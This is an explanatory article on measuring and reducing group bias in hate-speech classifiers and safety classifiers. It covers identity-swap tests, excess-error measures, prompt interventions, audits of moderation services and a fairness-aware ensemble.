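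Searching for misused words can take a long time. Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, to find which words contributed to the mistakes of five commercial services. They analysed only misclassified texts from two datasets but still needed more than a million queries, and the analyses of Perspective and Microsoft's service took two weeks of continuous requests. "Gay", "Muslim" and "Chinese" were among the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen. Plain occlusion may be the better choice, since it tracked unfair treatment much more closely than KernelSHAP in tests by Wang and colleagues.

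If the model's weights are public, a developer can also compute gradient scores or fine-tune the model with the training methods described earlier. Wang and colleagues tested their attribution penalties only on BERT and RoBERTa, so it is unclear how well the penalties would work on a model with billions of weights.

### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song ran an identity-swap test of prompted models. They took the 421 HateCheck templates shared by all seven groups, 325 of them hateful, and filled in each template once for each group, which gave 2,947 sentences. In September 2026 they asked four models for a label, a confidence and a brief reason for each sentence. The prompt did not define hate speech.

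Their main measure is excess error, which compares a model's mistakes about one group with its mistakes about the other six in the same templates:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left( e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6} \sum_{h \neq g} e_{th} \right)$$

Here $T$ is the set of templates, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model mislabels template $t$ when it names group $g$, and 0 otherwise. Wang and Song compute it separately for hateful and harmless templates.

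Suppose a model labels ten hateful templates. It misses one only when the template names women, one when it names either women or immigrants, and one only when it names immigrants. For women, these three templates contribute 1, 1 − 1/6 and −1/6, and the other seven contribute 0. Dividing the sum, 1.67, by ten gives an excess error of 16.7 percentage points. This equals the miss rate for women (20%) minus the average miss rate for the other six groups (3.3%).

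| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates whose label changes with the group | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

All four models would pass an ordinary accuracy test, and the least accurate one has the smallest gap. Hy4 missed about 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, roughly ten times its average miss rate for the other groups. It also had an excess of 2.9 points for immigrants.

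Some of the missed sentences are openly abusive. Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening" but flagged the same sentence about every other group. Wang and Song point out that BERT classifiers in 2021 also misclassified abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups. The templates are artificial and all four models come from Chinese companies, so the gap may be larger or smaller on real posts and with other models.

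### The reasons the models give

Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of a specific individual, but described the same sentence with "trans people" in place of "women" as hate speech against a group. To see how common this is, Wang and Song searched the models' explanations for mentions of a protected group and for claims that the sentence is personal or doesn't target a group. When DeepSeek, GLM or Hy4 failed to flag a sentence about women, 56% to 73% of the explanations claimed that it was personal or didn't target a group. When the same models correctly flagged the same templates about other groups, at most 7% did. For 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates and 9 of DeepSeek's 16, the explanation for the sentence about women included such a claim, while the explanation for another group's version mentioned a protected group.

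This is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison is between reasons for "non-hateful" answers and reasons for "hateful" ones, and a model that has just answered "non-hateful" can hardly then write that the sentence attacks a protected group. When Hy4 missed sentences about immigrants, 60% of its reasons also contained a denial or a personal reading, so the pattern isn't specific to women. The search phrases also included "toward a woman", with no equivalent for the other groups. Language models' explanations often don't match how they reach an answer, and Wang and Song treat the reasons only as the models' stated criteria.

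The models' other mistakes cast further doubt on those criteria. All four models got the same 26 sentences wrong, about ten times as many as Wang and Song expected by chance. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status, such as "You are human garbage", which the models flagged but HateCheck doesn't count as hate speech. If the models really cleared sentences for being aimed at an individual, they should have cleared many of these too.

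The wording may explain part of the difference. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas "that Muslim" draws attention to the group. A threat to murder "that woman" may therefore look less like hate speech than the same threat against "that trans person", though it is no less abusive. But this can't explain why Hy4 missed a sentence calling women in general sickening.

A developer can test a stated reason by changing the words it depends on. If Hy4 missed the first sentence because of "like you", it should flag "I really can't stand women".

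### Why the gaps in over-flagging mostly disappeared

On all of HateCheck's harmless sentences, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the templates shared across groups, GLM's excess false-positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 7.8, and most of the other apparent gaps in false positives also shrank towards zero.

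So the group's name is not the main cause of these false positives, but people who reclaim a slur still have their posts flagged. They need a model that handles reclaimed slurs better, and treating group names equally won't provide that.

A model can also make a harmful mistake equally often for every group. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, at similar rates for all groups. Comparing error rates across groups would not reveal this fault, so a developer also needs to check the error rate for each kind of sentence.

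### Changing the prompt

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest remedy. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but chance could explain either drop. GLM's excess barely changed. The definition may have helped a little (the interval for DeepSeek's change runs from −4.1 to 0.5 points), but it clearly did not close the gap.

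It also made Hy4 worse at protecting immigrants. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, and the explanation in its output was that immigrants were not on the list. A site that puts a definition in its prompt should therefore name every group it wants to protect and retest the classifier on all of them.

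Wang and colleagues tried a fairness instruction that tells the model not to rely on stereotypes or biases about race, gender or religion. The table shows its effect on Qwen3-4B with Civil Comments. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100, and lower is better except for accuracy.

| Groups compared | Prompt | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | False positive gap | False negative gap | Individual unfairness |
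|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | ordinary | 69.55 | 0.60 | 7.13 | 13.25 | 2.55 |
| Race | with instruction | 70.40 | 0.60 | 4.30 | 11.11 | 2.02 |
| Gender | ordinary | 79.75 | 0.00 | 1.40 | 3.71 | 2.41 |
| Gender | with instruction | 79.77 | 1.35 | 0.39 | 5.24 | 1.83 |
| Religion | ordinary | 77.50 | 17.40 | 21.07 | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| Religion | with instruction | 80.47 | 19.33 | 4.67 | 5.08 | 1.71 |

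The false positive gap between religions improved the most. For gender, the false negative gap and the accuracy gap both grew. The accuracy gap for religion also grew, even though the false positive and false negative gaps shrank. This can happen when one group's comments are toxic more often than another's.

Individual unfairness fell in all 18 comparisons, which included two other models and a second collection of comments, but the drops were small in absolute terms. For race, swapping the group changed Qwen3-4B's probability by an average of 2.0 percentage points, down from 2.6.

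Accuracy also rose in all 18 comparisons, in one case from 54% to 77%. The models may have been flagging too many harmless comments, and the instruction may have made them more lenient. Testing a control prompt with only an instruction to flag fewer comments would show how much of the gain is related to fairness.

Two other prompts did less well. Giving Qwen3-4B one toxic and one harmless example for each group increased individual unfairness for race, gender and religion. Asking it to imagine a world without the bias in question reduced individual unfairness for religion, from 3.32 to 2.20, but increased it for race and gender.

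Some researchers instead simulate the people targeted by hate speech. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), the moderating model takes input from agents that represent different communities, and the paper reports gains in accuracy and fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* tested personas from the targeted group and warns that such personas are hard to integrate into real moderation.

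### Audits of moderation services and safety classifiers

A site leaving Perspective could also choose a safety classifier, a language model that a company has fine-tuned to detect harmful text, often to screen chatbot prompts and replies. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general models on 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs. For each post, at least five members of the community the slur targets had judged whether the post reclaims the slur or uses it as an insult.

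No system agreed well with them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was worst for the slur reclaimed in Black communities. The purpose-built systems were not consistently better than the general ones. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it mainly to check chatbot conversations. Several of the general models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

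Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and insulting use to the prompts. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose for four systems and fell for two. They told ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy, and its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average probability of a violation that it assigned fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs and 0.06 for insults. Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart, so it may miss more real insults.

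The general models repeated words from the definitions in their explanations, whichever label they gave. This is another reason to be cautious about treating explanations as evidence of how a model classifies text.

Audits can also reach opposite conclusions about the same service. When Hartmann and colleagues swapped the names of majority and minority groups, OpenAI's service appeared the least biased of five. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, found OpenAI's service the least fair of four and Google's the fairest. They used two measures. Demographic parity compares the share of comments flagged for each group, whether or not the comments are toxic. The second measure makes the same comparison among comments that express a similar attitude towards the group.

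Suppose 30% of comments about gay people and 10% of comments about straight people are toxic. A perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 20 points, while one that flags every comment would have no gap. Google's service flagged many non-toxic comments, with a false positive rate of 58.4% on Civil Comments in Hartmann and colleagues' test, so its good parity score is not a reason to prefer it.

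Both audits found the strongest bias on sexual orientation. In Hartmann and colleagues' swaps, "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Both teams tested older versions of the services, so a site should repeat the swaps on the current version.

Safety classifiers also differ in what they cover. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) reports that they detect toxic text accurately but detect stereotypes about groups poorly. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three safety classifiers with four filters of the kind developers use to clean training data. One filter, a list of blocked words, agreed with the classifiers at kappas of 0.25 to 0.50, and the other three agreed with them only weakly. Replacing one kind of system with the other is therefore likely to change many of a site's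 decisions.

### Correcting a closed classifier from outside

A site can't retrain a closed service, but it can train a small model on the service's scores. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) describes one with about a thousand weights. The model combines three existing classifiers' scores for categories such as "threat" and "identity attack" into new scores that follow the site's own policy.

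The team trained this small model twice. After the first round, they measured which groups got scores that were too high for harmless texts or too low for harmful ones. They then added identity-swapped copies to the training data and drew more examples about the groups with the worst scores. To measure the effect, they used the average counterfactual variance (ACV):

$$\text{ACV} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Var}(C_i)$$

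$C_i$ is the set of scores for versions of text $i$ that differ only in the group they name, and $N$ is the number of such sets. The second round reduced this variance by 66.2% for hate and 61.9% for violence. Variance is based on squared differences, so a 66.2% drop means the typical spread of the scores fell by about 42%. The hate score for a question about how to advise someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02.

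Hate detection, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, got 1.8% worse on the original test set but 13.9% better on a version with swapped groups, so the loss was small compared with the gain in consistency.

The small model uses only the scores, not the text. If the existing classifiers give a friendly sentence about gay people the same scores in every category as an attack on them, the small model can't distinguish the two sentences. It may also need retraining when one of those classifiers changes significantly. The method should work with any prompted model that returns a probability, but Sturman and colleagues tested it only on models built for classification.
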